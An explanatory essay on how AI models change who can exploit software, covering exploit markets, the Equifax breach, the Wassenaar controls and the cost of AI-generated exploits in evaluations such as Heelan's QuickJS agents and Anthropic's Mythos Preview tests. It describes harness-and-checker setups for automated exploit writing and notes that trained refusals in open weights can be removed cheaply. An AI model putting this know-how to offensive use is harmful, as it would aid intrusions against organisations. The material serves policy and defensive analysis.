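# Who can exploit software when AI models hold the expertise: access control, open weights and computing power

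## What an exploit is and what it takes to make one

Software exploitation means using a mistake in a program to make a computer do something its owner does not permit. The mistake is called a vulnerability, and the working program or input that takes advantage of it is called an exploit. Large programs nearly always contain vulnerabilities, but for decades few people could turn one into a working exploit against a well-built system. Attackers without such experts had to buy exploits, reuse old ones or try something easier, such as tricking an employee into revealing a password. AI models can now do much of this work. Attackers therefore depend less on trained people and more on access to a capable model and money to run it, which also changes which controls could limit attacks.

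### The basic terms, in one case

In 2017 intruders broke into Equifax, an American credit reporting agency, through its online portal for disputes. The portal used Apache Struts, a free framework for building web applications. On 7 March the Apache Software Foundation, the volunteer body that maintains Struts, announced and fixed a vulnerability in the framework. The Hacker News (2017), a trade news site, reported that attacks on web servers began right after the disclosure, once example exploit code was online. Equifax had not installed the fix. On 7 September it announced a breach affecting 143 million consumers.

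Before Apache had a fix, the flaw was a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maker has not yet fixed, usually because the maker does not know of it. The name refers to the number of days the maker has had to deal with the problem, according to *Crash (exploit) and burn*, DeSombre Bernsen's (2025) study of the trade in exploits. NIST's *Zero-Day Attack*, an entry in the US standards institute's glossary, instead requires only that the flaw was previously unknown. *Improving Definitions of Common Terms*, from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, lists three meanings, based variously on what the maker knows, what the public knows and whether a fix exists. The differences matter mostly for counting zero-days, because a flaw that its maker has known about for a month and not yet fixed qualifies under only some of these definitions.

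From 7 March the Struts flaw was an n-day, a vulnerability that is publicly known or already fixed but still exploitable on machines that nobody has updated. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and users installing it, and Equifax had still not installed the fix when the intruders broke in. States and large criminal groups use n-days, as do attackers who cannot get zero-days, and n-day exploits make up most of those used in real attacks, according to the Atlantic Council's *A Primer on the Proliferation of Offensive Cyber Capabilities* (2021).

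A fix helps attackers because a skilled person can compare the program before and after the update and work out what was repaired, as Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) at the AI developer Anthropic explain in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*. They looked at patches to Firefox, which is close to the best case for defenders because the browser downloads its own updates. Even there, the median gap between a fix and the release that carried it to users was 19 days.

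### From a flaw to an intrusion

The defence contractor Lockheed Martin divides a typical attack into seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponisation, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind use this chain in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* to work out where AI might help an attacker most. But the chain gives little detail on making the exploit, which required much of the rare skill. For a question about skill, it is more useful to divide an attack into finding a flaw, triggering it, gaining control, reaching a target, staying unnoticed and profiting.

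Finding a flaw has mostly meant reading the target's code, which can run from hundreds to millions of lines, and looking for small oddities. To recognise one, a researcher needs to know in depth how the product works. When the maker keeps the source code secret, as Microsoft does with Windows, the researcher has to reconstruct the program's logic from the compiled version, which is called reverse engineering.

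Triggering the flaw means making the program run into it on demand, which usually causes a crash. Xiao and colleagues count this among the hardest steps, because it proves that the attacker has located the flaw and understands what sets it off. But a crash only stops the program. To gain control, the attacker must get the program to carry out their instructions despite protections designed to prevent this. When the Anthropic team gave Claude Opus 4.8 the patches for 18 Firefox flaws, the model produced a crash for 11 and a working exploit for two.

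Buyers also require an exploit to work reliably and without alerting anyone, preferably on several versions of the target. Attackers often have to chain several exploits together to compromise a modern business system. DeSombre Bernsen, who interviewed about thirty people in and around the exploit trade, estimates that the whole job takes six to eighteen months of full-time work for a widely used product. That work may be wasted if the product's maker finds and fixes the flaw in the meantime, or if another researcher discovers it independently.

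The Equifax intruders had no need to do any of this from scratch. Apache had announced the flaw and example code was in circulation. Their labour lay in the later stages, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Military Personnel Charged with Computer Fraud, Economic Espionage and Wire Fraud*, a 2020 announcement, sets out in some detail. It names four members of China's military as the intruders. (These are allegations in an indictment, and the account that follows is the prosecutors'.)

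The intruders reached the target through the portal, which was open to the internet. They studied it and collected login credentials that let them move further into the network. This stage requires a good working knowledge of how companies set up their systems and, in other attacks, skill at deceiving people. To stay unnoticed, they routed their traffic through about 34 servers in nearly 20 countries, used encrypted channels inside the network to blend in with its ordinary traffic, and wiped log files daily. That takes discipline and a supply of machines more than brilliance. Profiting took weeks. The intruders ran about 9,000 queries to learn how the databases fitted together and where the valuable records were, then compressed the data, split it up and moved it abroad. A state profits from the information itself, but a criminal group still has to turn its access into money through ransom,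 fraud or sale, which requires partners and payment channels.

Rodriguez and colleagues use the word bottleneck for a stage that is seriously difficult for the attacker. They name vulnerability research, exploit development and sophisticated social engineering as the bottlenecks that kept complex attacks in the hands of well-resourced groups. This also protected organisations those groups did not attack, an effect that Irregular's *Offense at Scale*, an essay by a company that tests AI models for offensive skill, calls "attacker scarcity". According to the essay, a software firm with 50 employees faces little risk of an expert intrusion because the experts have better targets, not because the firm has good defences. The essay also points out that a model can change the cost of an attack without carrying out every stage on its own, if it speeds up the bottleneck and a human does the rest.

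### Expertise as a file

People take years to learn this work, and whoever wants it done has to recruit, pay and trust them. Security experts whom DeSombre Bernsen interviewed guessed that thousands of people worldwide can find zero-days and write exploits for them. A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts to make the model better at its task. Anyone who has the weights can copy them like other data, and every copy has all of the model's skill. With enough chips, one model can run many times at once, with each run working on a different program.

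Attackers have long shared exploits, as they did with the Struts code in 2017. A copied exploit works against only one flaw, and only on machines without the fix. But someone who copies a model's weights can use the model to write new exploits, including for flaws that nobody has attacked before.

Running a model many times also helps because a later attempt may succeed where the first failed. Xiao and colleagues tested three models on the same 18 Firefox flaws, running each model 50 times per flaw. Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, triggered a crash in all 50 runs for seven of the flaws. The two weaker models each did so for only one flaw. So an attacker can still get results with a less reliable model, but has to pay for the failed runs too.

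Models read and write in tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word. Developers charge by the token, and the number of tokens is the usual measure of how much computing a task has used. Using more tokens often produces a better result. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports particularly large gains on complex reasoning, in fields including software engineering, when models work through more intermediate steps before they answer. Computing power therefore affects both how many attempts an attacker can make and how good each one is.

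A model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, which some researchers call scaffolding: software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. In the Firefox tests, the harness gave the model a command line and a text editor on an isolated machine with no internet connection, supplied the public patch, and allowed three million tokens per attempt. A separate program then counted a crash only if it happened on the old version of the software and not on the repaired one. The tests that Rodriguez and colleagues ran in 2025 allowed the model 30 commands per challenge. Test results may therefore differ as much because of the harness and budget as because of the model, and a real attacker can choose their own harness and budget.

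The tasks differ too. Many tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find a piece of text hidden behind a flaw, often in a single program. More elaborate tests use a cyber range, a simulated computer network built to test attack and defence, where the model must move from machine to machine. Ranges therefore help measure how well a model handles the later stages of an intrusion, which tests of exploit writing barely cover.

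### Hosted and open-weight models

Who can use a model depends on where its weights are. A hosted model runs on computers that its developer controls, and users can only send it text and get text back, without ever holding the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such models open source, but De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, points out that most of them do not meet the stricter definition, which also requires the training data and code. An attacker can run and modify a model without that data or code.

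The difference determines which safeguards are possible. The host of a model can train it to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, limit each customer's use, watch accounts for signs of abuse, ban abusers, and withdraw the model. It can also practise trusted access, giving vetted users abilities that it refuses to the general public. None of these measures is reliable alone, so developers combine them. The *International AI Safety Report*'s Second Key Update (2025), from a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this approach defence-in-depth.

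Publishing a model's weights removes most of its safeguards. De Gregorio notes that rate limits, access controls and monitoring work only when the user has to run the model on the developer's computers. Trained refusals remain in the published weights, but users can train them away for far less than it cost to make the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that whoever makes such a modification can share the altered copy with many people. The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer. Although Z.AI publishes weights itself, the framework treats release as irreversible, since a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but cannot withdraw them afterwards.

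Open-weight models are also useful for defense, because a hospital or a bank can run one on its own machines and look for flaws in its own systems without sending sensitive data elsewhere. Although the weights are free to download, Tse and colleagues observe that running and adapting the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and technical expertise, and they conclude that the risk from malicious use of these models lies mainly with well-resourced groups. The developer of a hosted model can control access only while the weights stay secret, since a thief who copied them would have everything that a download gives.

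### Four things an attacker may lack

Skill is only one of four possible limits. An attacker may also lack access to a capable model, because the best ones are hosted and the developer refuses or bans the account. An attacker with access may lack the computing power, or the money for tokens, to run the model long enough. An attacker with all of these may still lack other things an operation needs. The Atlantic Council counts exploits as one of five pillars of offensive capability, alongside malware, the servers and accounts that control it, the management of the operation, and training. Its example is Stuxnet, the sabotage program attributed to the United States and Israel that damaged Iranian centrifuges. Stuxnet used five zero-day exploits, but it also required detailed knowledge of the machinery at one site, a way to deliver the program, and testing.

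Xiao and colleagues write that the constraint for n-days is now "just a few thousand dollars and API access", an API being the connection through which programs use a hosted model. Their evidence is the exploits that Mythos Preview built for Windows flaws at an average of about $2,000 each. This supports the claim well for making exploits, but not for whole intrusions. The Windows flaws in the test all let someone who already has limited access to a machine take it over completely, so a real attacker would first have to gain that limited access. Xiao and colleagues themselves note that attackers must still find targets, deliver the exploit and evade detection. API access is also a bigger requirement than it sounds, because only the strongest of the models they tested on Windows completed any exploit there, and its developer decides who may use it and with which safeguards on.

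Attackers differ in which of the four limits holds them back. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish capability uplift, where AI lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, where it lets attackers work faster and on a larger scale. An intelligence agency already has exploit writers, servers and patience, and would gain mostly throughput. A ransomware gang that knows how to extort companies but has always relied on other people's exploits could gain a new capability. The effect on amateurs is the hardest to predict. An amateur with the Struts exploit in March 2017 could have got into Equifax the same way the attackers did, but would then have had to spend weeks working through unfamiliar databases on a network where logs recorded every step.

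## Historical records: how scarce skill limited attackers

The most detailed record of how experts make exploits covers 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 and the vulnerabilities they used. It appears in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the American research institute RAND (Ablon and Bogart, 2017). The data came from a private research group, code-named BUSBY in the study, that worked as a proxy for a nation-state. The data included the product, the developer, and the dates when someone found the flaw and finished the exploit. Microsoft products accounted for 55 of the flaws and Linux for 39.

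Ablon (2017), presenting the study at the Black Hat security conference, reported that BUSBY's developers took a median of 22 days to develop an exploit, and that over 70 per cent of the exploits took a month or less. DeSombre Bernsen's estimate of six to eighteen months for a widely used product is longer because it covers the whole job, whereas RAND started counting only once a developer had an exploitable flaw. Targets have probably also become harder to exploit. Even within the RAND data, developers moved to a different type of memory flaw after software makers introduced new protections around 2007.

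Some of the flaws were still secret when the data ended, so Ablon and Bogart could not simply average their lifetimes. They used Kaplan-Meier analysis, a method from medical statistics for estimating survival when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They estimated that a zero-day lasted 6.9 years on average before it became public. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Outsiders independently found and disclosed 5.7 per cent of the flaws BUSBY held in a typical year, and 40 per cent over the full 14 years.

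Ablon offers two explanations for the low yearly figure. Flaws may be so plentiful that two searchers seldom find the same one, or so hard to find that few searchers succeed. Either would fit a world with few experts, but if skill becomes common, defenders might find and fix a small stock of flaws, but not a vast one. The data cannot show which explanation is right because it compares one group's stock with public disclosures, so a flaw that BUSBY and a rival government both kept secret counts as undiscovered. Ablon also warns that the results apply only to similar collections, and a state's proxy is a poor guide to what criminals could do.

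### What buyers paid

Brokers who buy exploits and resell them, mostly to governments, used to keep their prices quiet. But in November 2015 one of them, Zerodium, published a price list, according to Security Affairs' *Zerodium price list for secret Hacking methods*. By 2019 it was offering up to $2.5 million for a "zero-click" attack on an Android phone, which needs no action from the phone's owner, according to CERT-EU (2019), the security team of the EU's institutions. Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, raised its top offer from $3 million in 2019 to $9 million in 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. The Russian broker Operation Zero was already offering up to $20 million in 2023, and Red Hot Cyber's *$20 million in zero-day exploits from broker Advanced Security Solutions* (2025) describes a new Emirati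 firm with the same top offer.

Phones are the extreme case, though. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege*, by a security company that buys flaws itself and reports them to the products' makers, collected brokers' public lists as of early 2026. Crowdfense's list shows how much the price depended on the target:

| Target | Crowdfense's listed price |
|---|---|
| iPhone, zero-click | $5–7 million |
| Android phone, zero-click | $5 million |
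| Chrome on a desktop computer | $1.5 million |
| Windows, zero-click | $1 million |
| Apache web server | $500,000 |
| Firefox | $300,000 |
| Cisco or Fortinet firewall or router | $100,000 |
| Home router (D-Link, TP-Link, Netgear) | $50,000 |

TrendAI argues that exploits for firewalls and similar devices are underpriced, because a single one has let attackers into hundreds of organisations. The price may be low partly because these exploits are easier to develop. A later RAND study found that flaws in business IT infrastructure lasted 1,115 days on average, longer than those in most other software, and inferred that exploits for this infrastructure cost less to develop.

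Advertised prices are only offers, and actual prices can be higher or lower. According to SecurityWeek, the head of Operation Zero said that rival brokers probably paid more than their outdated price lists suggested. One research firm told Ablon and Bogart that it charged three to five times Zerodium's published prices. *A WhatsApp zero-day exploit can cost several million dollars* (Paganini, 2023) reports that leaked documents put the 2021 price of a zero-click exploit for WhatsApp on Android at between $1.7 million and $8 million. But most exploits on the grey market, where governments and their suppliers buy, sold for $50,000 to $100,000 when RAND studied the market. Some offers may not be serious. Krebs on Security (2026) found that a startup advertising million-dollar payouts belonged to two convicted felons who had previously run fake intelligence companies.

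An exploit's price also does not measure the labour behind it. Ablon and Bogart found that the buyer often decided what an exploit was worth, however long it had taken to make. People who could write exploits also had lawful customers. By October 2025 Apple was offering $2 million for a zero-click exploit, according to a reader's comment on Schneier's post *Apple's Bug Bounty Program* (2025). A criminal group without its own experts had to outbid such buyers or find sellers who did not care who their customers were.

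### Who used zero-days

Google publishes a yearly count of the zero-days it knows attackers used. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 for 2025, after 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. According to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026), Google could attribute only 42 of the 90 to a type of user, and it attributed 18 of these, definitely or probably, to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spyware to governments. For the first time, Google attributed more zero-days to these vendors and their customers than to traditional state espionage groups.

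Among state-backed groups, Chinese ones used the most, with at least ten in 2025, twice as many as in 2024. Google attributed five to North Korea in 2024 and none in 2025. Groups seeking money used nine in 2025, compared with five in 2024 and ten in 2023. Two of the nine reportedly led to ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays.

These figures suggest that few criminals had zero-days, but they are weaker evidence than they look. Google counts only flaws that somebody caught and disclosed, and the attacker is unknown for more than half of those in 2025. Charrier and colleagues say their count of 14 zero-days in firewalls, routers and similar equipment is probably too low, because most of these devices cannot run the software that detects intrusions. Google also counts each flaw separately, so a single phone attack that chains three flaws adds three to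 the total. The total doesn't show how many victims each flaw affected. In 2025 extortionists used one or two zero-days in Oracle's business software to steal data from numerous organisations, starting weeks before a fix existed.

Jay Jacobs, Sasha Romanosky and colleagues found in 2020 that attackers had exploited about 5 per cent of some 76,000 vulnerabilities published between 2009 and 2018. A shortage of people who could write exploits could explain this figure, but so could a lack of need, since an attacker who already has one way into a product gains little from a second. The figure may also be too low, because the researchers relied largely on security systems that recognise known attacks, which can easily miss an exploit used quietly against a few targets.

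### Skill that attackers bought or copied

Many of the attackers in these records had not written the exploits they used. At least 80 countries have bought commercial spyware, according to DFRLab's *Mythical Beasts and Where to Find Them* (2024). Google attributed to spyware vendors 35 of the 72 zero-days known to have hit its products since mid-2014, SiliconANGLE (2024) reported. The vendor Intellexa offered to put spyware on ten phones for €8 million, The Record reported. The price included a year of maintenance, with new zero-days to replace any that were patched, and staff to run the operation at the customer's offices. A government with enough money and a willing vendor could therefore attack without exploit writers of its own.

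Criminals could get exploits more cheaply by renting exploit kits, which were available by the early 2010s and try a set of exploits on each visitor to a web page. The best known, Blackhole, cost about $1,500 a year. Its customers didn't need to know how the exploits worked, but the kit relied mostly on n-days, which are vulnerabilities that are already publicly known. Metasploit, a free framework first released in 2003, gave professional testers and anyone else a library of working exploits with a common set of commands.

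The largest demonstration of copied skill came in May 2017, when WannaCry, a ransomware program that spread between computers by itself, hit more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries within days. It used EternalBlue, a Windows exploit that the US National Security Agency had built and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published in April. Microsoft had released a fix in March. WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital and other health service trusts in England. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. WannaCry's makers had copied the exploit, which was the hardest part, and the rest of the program was poorly made. A researcher halted the outbreak by registering a web address that the program checked for, and victims paid only about $140,000.

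Thefts of this kind have continued. Peter Williams, a manager at an American defence contractor, stole eight of the company's exploit components, which were meant only for the US government and selected allies. According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he sold them to a Russian broker for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, and his employer lost $35 million. The Hacker News (2026) identifies the broker as Operation Zero and reports that, according to the US Treasury, the broker resold the tools to at least one unauthorised user.

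Coruna, a kit of 23 iPhone exploits, shows how widely such tools can spread. Google's researchers first saw a spyware vendor's customer use it in February 2025. By July a suspected Russian espionage group was using it against visitors to Ukrainian websites, and in December it turned up on fake Chinese gambling and cryptocurrency sites, according to Help Net Security's *Coruna*. SecurityWeek reports that the security firm iVerify called it the first observed mass exploitation of iPhones. But the kit worked only on iOS versions released up to December 2023, so the criminals would need new exploits once their victims updated.

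### Earlier automation

Computer scientists had tried to automate the expert's work long before language models could help. In 2011 Thanassis Avgerinos, David Brumley and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University presented a system called AEG, for automatic exploit generation. It treated a program's input as an unknown, worked out the conditions the input had to meet to put the program in a dangerous state, and solved for an input that met them. The team ran it on 14 open-source programs and got 16 working exploits, two of them for previously unreported flaws.

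In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which seven machines attacked and defended software with no human help. The winner, Mayhem, earned its makers $2 million but then came last in a contest against the best human teams.

Neither result put experts out of work, because both came from limited settings. AEG handled only two simple types of flaw. The Grand Challenge ran on a purpose-built operating system that offered programs seven basic functions, compared with hundreds on an ordinary one. Methods that reason through a program path by path also work less well on large programs, because each decision in the code can double the number of paths. Finding flaws in large products therefore still required someone who could guess where to look. Automation helped a great deal with fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of altered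 inputs until it crashes. But a person usually had to judge whether an attacker could use the crash and then build the exploit.

### The Wassenaar controls

Governments have also tried to keep expertise from spreading. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 41 states then coordinated export controls on arms and on civilian goods with military uses, added entries on "intrusion software" to its lists. The main concern was companies that sold spyware to repressive governments. The entries covered systems for creating, delivering and operating such software, and the technology for developing it.

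Security researchers objected most to the last item, since an explanation of how an exploit works is arguably technology for developing one. A researcher might have needed a licence to report a flaw to a foreign manufacturer, or even to discuss it with a foreign colleague in the same office. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rules in 2015, Google said it might have to apply for tens of thousands of licences. Hewlett-Packard withdrew that year from a hacking contest in Tokyo that it normally sponsored, citing the controls. Better drafting alone would not solve the problem, because people who look for flaws hold much the same knowledge until they act, whatever their aims. A policy primer by Wilson and Schulman lists independent researchers, academic teams, technology companies and governments among these people. Some want to fix the flaws they find, while others want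 to use or sell them.

The United States dropped its draft, and in 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and the response to attacks. An American rule took effect in 2022. There is little sign that any of this made expertise harder to buy. Italy gave the spyware maker Hacking Team a general export licence under the new controls and revoked it only in 2016, after intruders had published the company's internal files. Crowdfense is based in the United Arab Emirates, which is not a member of the arrangement. Russia is a member, but each member decides on its own licences, and the United States imposed sanctions on Operation Zero instead.

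### Whether skill was the main limit

Most criminals did not need an exploit. Verizon's 2025 review of data breaches found that intruders got in with stolen login details in 22 per cent of cases, through phishing (tricking people with fake messages) in 16 per cent, and by exploiting a vulnerability in 20 per cent. The incident-response firm Mandiant, whose clients tend to be larger, ranked exploits first that year, at 33 per cent of the intrusions where it could identify the way in. The figures probably differ because the two firms see different victims' cases. Neither figure shows how many of the exploits took skill to make, and breach statistics leave out most ordinary fraud, which works by deceiving people.

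Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft made the economic version of this argument in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). They asked why most internet users came to no harm each year when so many had weak defences, and answered that an attack has to be profitable on average across everyone it is tried on. Knowing the name of someone's dog might open an occasional bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names would cost more than the accounts would yield. The same reasoning applies to companies. Suppose an intrusion takes $20,000 of expert labour and one attempt in ten brings a $50,000 ransom. Ten attempts would cost $200,000 and bring in $50,000, so nobody would make them, however many experts were available.

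The argument is strong for mass attacks on ordinary users, but it does not show that skill was unimportant, because the expert's pay is part of the cost. If the labour in the example fell to $2,000, the ten attempts would cost $20,000 and make a profit. A later paper by the same two researchers is a stronger objection to the idea that scarce skill held criminals back. They argued in 2012 that thieves already had more stolen bank passwords than they could use, because too few people were willing to move the money. Cheaper break-ins would not have helped such thieves. Ransomware groups have partly escaped this limit, since their victims can pay them directly in cryptocurrency.

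Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, extends the point to attackers in general. He sorts them into those who rob individuals, those who extort organisations and those who serve states, and argues that no single task holds back most of the attacker economy. He offers little evidence for this, but payment services and brokers selling stolen access had made it easier for a gang to buy whatever it could not do itself.

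The political scientist Max Smeets argues in *No Shortcuts* (2022) that people and organisation matter more than exploits for states. He says a military cyber force needs people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and an organisational structure. The people include system administrators, analysts, linguists and lawyers as well as exploit writers, and the state has to get them to work together for years. Operations against firewalls and similar devices give his argument some support. TrendAI describes a Chinese-linked group that began exploiting a flaw in Ivanti's remote-access product in March 2025, three to four weeks after the fix, so it did not need a zero-day. But Smeets is writing about forces that want to disrupt an enemy's systems when ordered to. A government that only wants to read a dissident's messages can buy most of the organisation along with the exploit, as Intellexa's offer shows.

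Scarce skill therefore limited attackers most clearly when the target was an up-to-date phone or browser. Attackers without experts had to pay millions for an exploit or do without, and states and their suppliers dominated these attacks. Skill was less clearly the limit for office firewalls and business software. A successful ransomware group could have afforded a $100,000 exploit, and some criminals did use zero-days against such products, so the number of profitable victims and the labour of each intrusion probably mattered as much as skill. Exploit skill hardly limited attacks on individuals and badly maintained networks.

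The effect of scarce skill is hardest to judge for small and medium-sized organisations that kept their systems reasonably up to date. Irregular's idea of attacker scarcity is mainly about them, although it says that large companies have also planned around a limited number of serious attempts. Records can confirm that few experts attacked these smaller organisations, but not why, because nobody records the break-ins that experts considered and decided against.

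## Cost calculations: when computing power becomes the limit

Experts can attack only so many organisations, but a model can work on as many targets as somebody will pay for. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (January 2026), the security researcher Sean Heelan writes that he expects states and criminal groups will soon be limited by their "token throughput over time, and not the number of hackers they employ". He was writing mainly about exploit development, but also about breaking into networks and staying in them.

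Heelan bases this on an experiment. He had used a model to find a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. He then built agents, which are models set up to work unattended, on Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and asked them to write exploits for the flaw in six scenarios with different protections and goals. They produced more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 in four.

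Most of the scenarios took the agents less than an hour. Heelan gave each agent ten runs and allowed 30 million tokens per run, which cost about $30 with Opus 4.5. In the hardest scenario, he switched on several modern protections and removed the program's functions for handling files, then asked for an exploit that could still write a file. GPT-5.2 succeeded in just over three hours, using 50 million tokens at a cost of about $50. However, Heelan was running four agents at once, so the total cost was closer to $150.

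He cautions that QuickJS has about a tenth of the code of the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox and is at least ten times simpler. He also notes that the agents used known gaps in the protections, as human exploit writers usually do, and found no new general way to defeat any of them. The experiment therefore shows that agents with enough tokens could produce exploits for a modest target in January 2026, but it does not settle whether they could do so for large ones.

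### Tasks that more spending can solve

Heelan says a task can be industrialised, meaning that results depend on the number of tokens spent, if it meets two conditions. An agent must be able to search for solutions without human help, which requires a suitable environment, the right tools and a model good enough to choose sensible next steps. There must also be a fast, accurate and automatic way to check whether a solution works. Exploit development meets both conditions unusually well. Success is easy to check because an exploit makes a program do something it otherwise can't. In some of Heelan's scenarios, a checking program waited for a network connection that QuickJS could not normally make.

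Someone has to build the environment and the checker, and in this case it was an expert, Heelan. That labour is easy to overlook because the bill covers only tokens. But he had to do it only once for 40 exploits, and he published the code.

Thomas Ptacek (2026), in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, reaches a similar conclusion from what experts chose to work on. Ptacek, who found and exploited flaws for a living for 15 years, argues that a scarcity of "elite attention" has protected computers as much as good engineering has. Experts would learn obscure details of how browsers draw fonts because a browser exploit was worth the effort, but few studied routers, printers or hospital equipment as closely. A ransom from a regional hospital chain is lucrative, but less so than a reliable exploit for Chrome. Ptacek expects attackers with AI models to target everything instead of choosing between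 targets.

Ptacek's main example is a method used by Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic. A short script repeatedly prompts the model to look for a flaw in a project, starting from a different file each time so that it doesn't repeat the same search. The script then prompts the model to verify every report. According to Ptacek, nearly all the resulting reports are correct.

The veteran researchers Ptacek consulted agreed with the direction of his forecast, but some doubted the details. One expected layers of protection to keep exploits difficult even once flaws are easy to find. Another pointed out that experts have never written down many of their techniques, so models may not have learned them. Ptacek accepts that this could leave work for the very best people, but he replies that most exploits need no new technique and that his own most damaging finds tended to be boring.

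### The cost of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, regardless of how the other attempts turn out. All of n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

On average it takes 1/p attempts to get a success, so the expected cost per success is c/p.

If a model succeeds in 2 per cent of attempts and each attempt costs $20, the expected cost of a success is $20/0.02, or $1,000. An attacker who pays for 35 attempts ($700) has about a 51 per cent chance of at least one success, and 150 attempts ($3,000) raise the chance to about 95 per cent. A test report that gave only the model's 98 per cent failure rate would make it look safer than these costs suggest.

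Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes that testers report this expected cost alongside the success rate, and gives two measured examples. A leading model solved a challenge about misused cryptography in 1.7 per cent of runs, at $3.81 a run, or $224 per success. On a second challenge, which involved moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw, the model succeeded in about 4.2 per cent of runs, at $40.18 a run, or $965 per success. The successful runs cost only $2.87 and $7.15, because a run ends once the model reaches the goal, while a failing run uses its whole allowance. Reporting only the cost of a successful run therefore makes an attack look far cheaper than it is.

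A result of zero successes is harder to interpret. After 100 failures at $20 each, p could still be as high as about 3 per cent, by the usual statistical rule that the upper limit is roughly 3/n. The cost per success could then be as low as $670, or the model might never succeed. Irregular wants testers to state how much they spent before giving up, since failure after $10,000 of tokens means much more than failure after $2.

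The formula also assumes that attempts fail independently, which is often untrue. If a task is beyond the model, every attempt fails for the same reason. Suppose the 2 per cent in the example is an average across flaws, half of which the model exploits in 4 per cent of attempts and half of which it never exploits. For a flaw picked at random, 150 attempts then give a 50 per cent chance of success instead of 95, and further spending adds almost nothing. This hurts an attacker who needs one particular target, but one who will take any target can give up early and move on to the next flaw, still spending an average of about $1,000 per success.

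The programmer antirez makes this objection about a flaw that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. According to antirez, repeated runs eventually explore the same possibilities, and from then on the model's intelligence is the limit. When antirez tried a smaller open-weight model on the same code, it flagged suspicious passages but did not identify how they combined into a flaw.

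That trial was informal and covered only one flaw. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when the Anthropic team repeated the experiment. The test left out the browser's sandbox, an important further protection. If the two models made similar numbers of attempts, the older one would match the newer one's cost per exploit only if each of its attempts cost about one-ninetieth as much. But the older model did sometimes succeed, so paying for more attempts could partly make up for its weakness here, which was not possible in antirez's trial.

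Better models have raised this limit but not removed it. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which used real software and hardware, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 39 per cent of attempts at the challenges rated hard, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

### What Mythos Preview's results cost

Anthropic published what it would have cost, at the prices it charges customers, to get some of Mythos Preview's results in early 2026.

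| Target | What the model did | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | About 1,000 searches, which produced several dozen findings | Under $20,000 |
| FFmpeg, a widely used video library | Several hundred searches, which produced several important flaws | About $10,000 |
| Linux, starting from a known flaw | An exploit that gives an ordinary user full control | Under $1,000 |
| Linux, combining two known flaws | An exploit with the same effect | Under $2,000 |

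The most serious OpenBSD flaw was 27 years old and would let an attacker crash machines over a network. The run that found it cost less than $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. If only one run in 1,000 found it, the best estimate of its cost is the whole $20,000. That estimate is very uncertain because it is based on a single success. The 95 per cent interval for p, the probability that a run finds the flaw, is about 0.003 to 0.56 per cent, so at $20 a run the expected cost could be anything from under $4,000 to nearly $800,000. The runs also weren't true repeats, since each concentrated on a different file. The average over all findings is more informative. Several dozen findings for $20,000 is a few hundred dollars each.

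However, a model may find a flaw that is hard to exploit. The team thinks this is true of the 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw it describes in detail. The Linux figures are better evidence of what exploits cost. The team gave the model 100 known Linux flaws, and the model chose 40 as promising and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. If the failed attempts cost no more than the $2,000 example, the expected cost per exploit was under $4,000. The two exploits in the table each took a day or less, and the team says such work has historically taken a skilled researcher days to weeks.

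These prices are not directly comparable with what brokers pay. Both Linux exploits require an existing account on the machine and a permission that is switched off on most well-secured machines. Mythos Preview also found flaws in Linux that an outsider could trigger over a network, but it could not turn any of them into a working exploit, even after several thousand scans. The published costs exclude the staff who built the harness and the contractors who checked reports by hand. A criminal could skip some of that checking, because running an exploit shows whether it works.

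### What a larger budget buys

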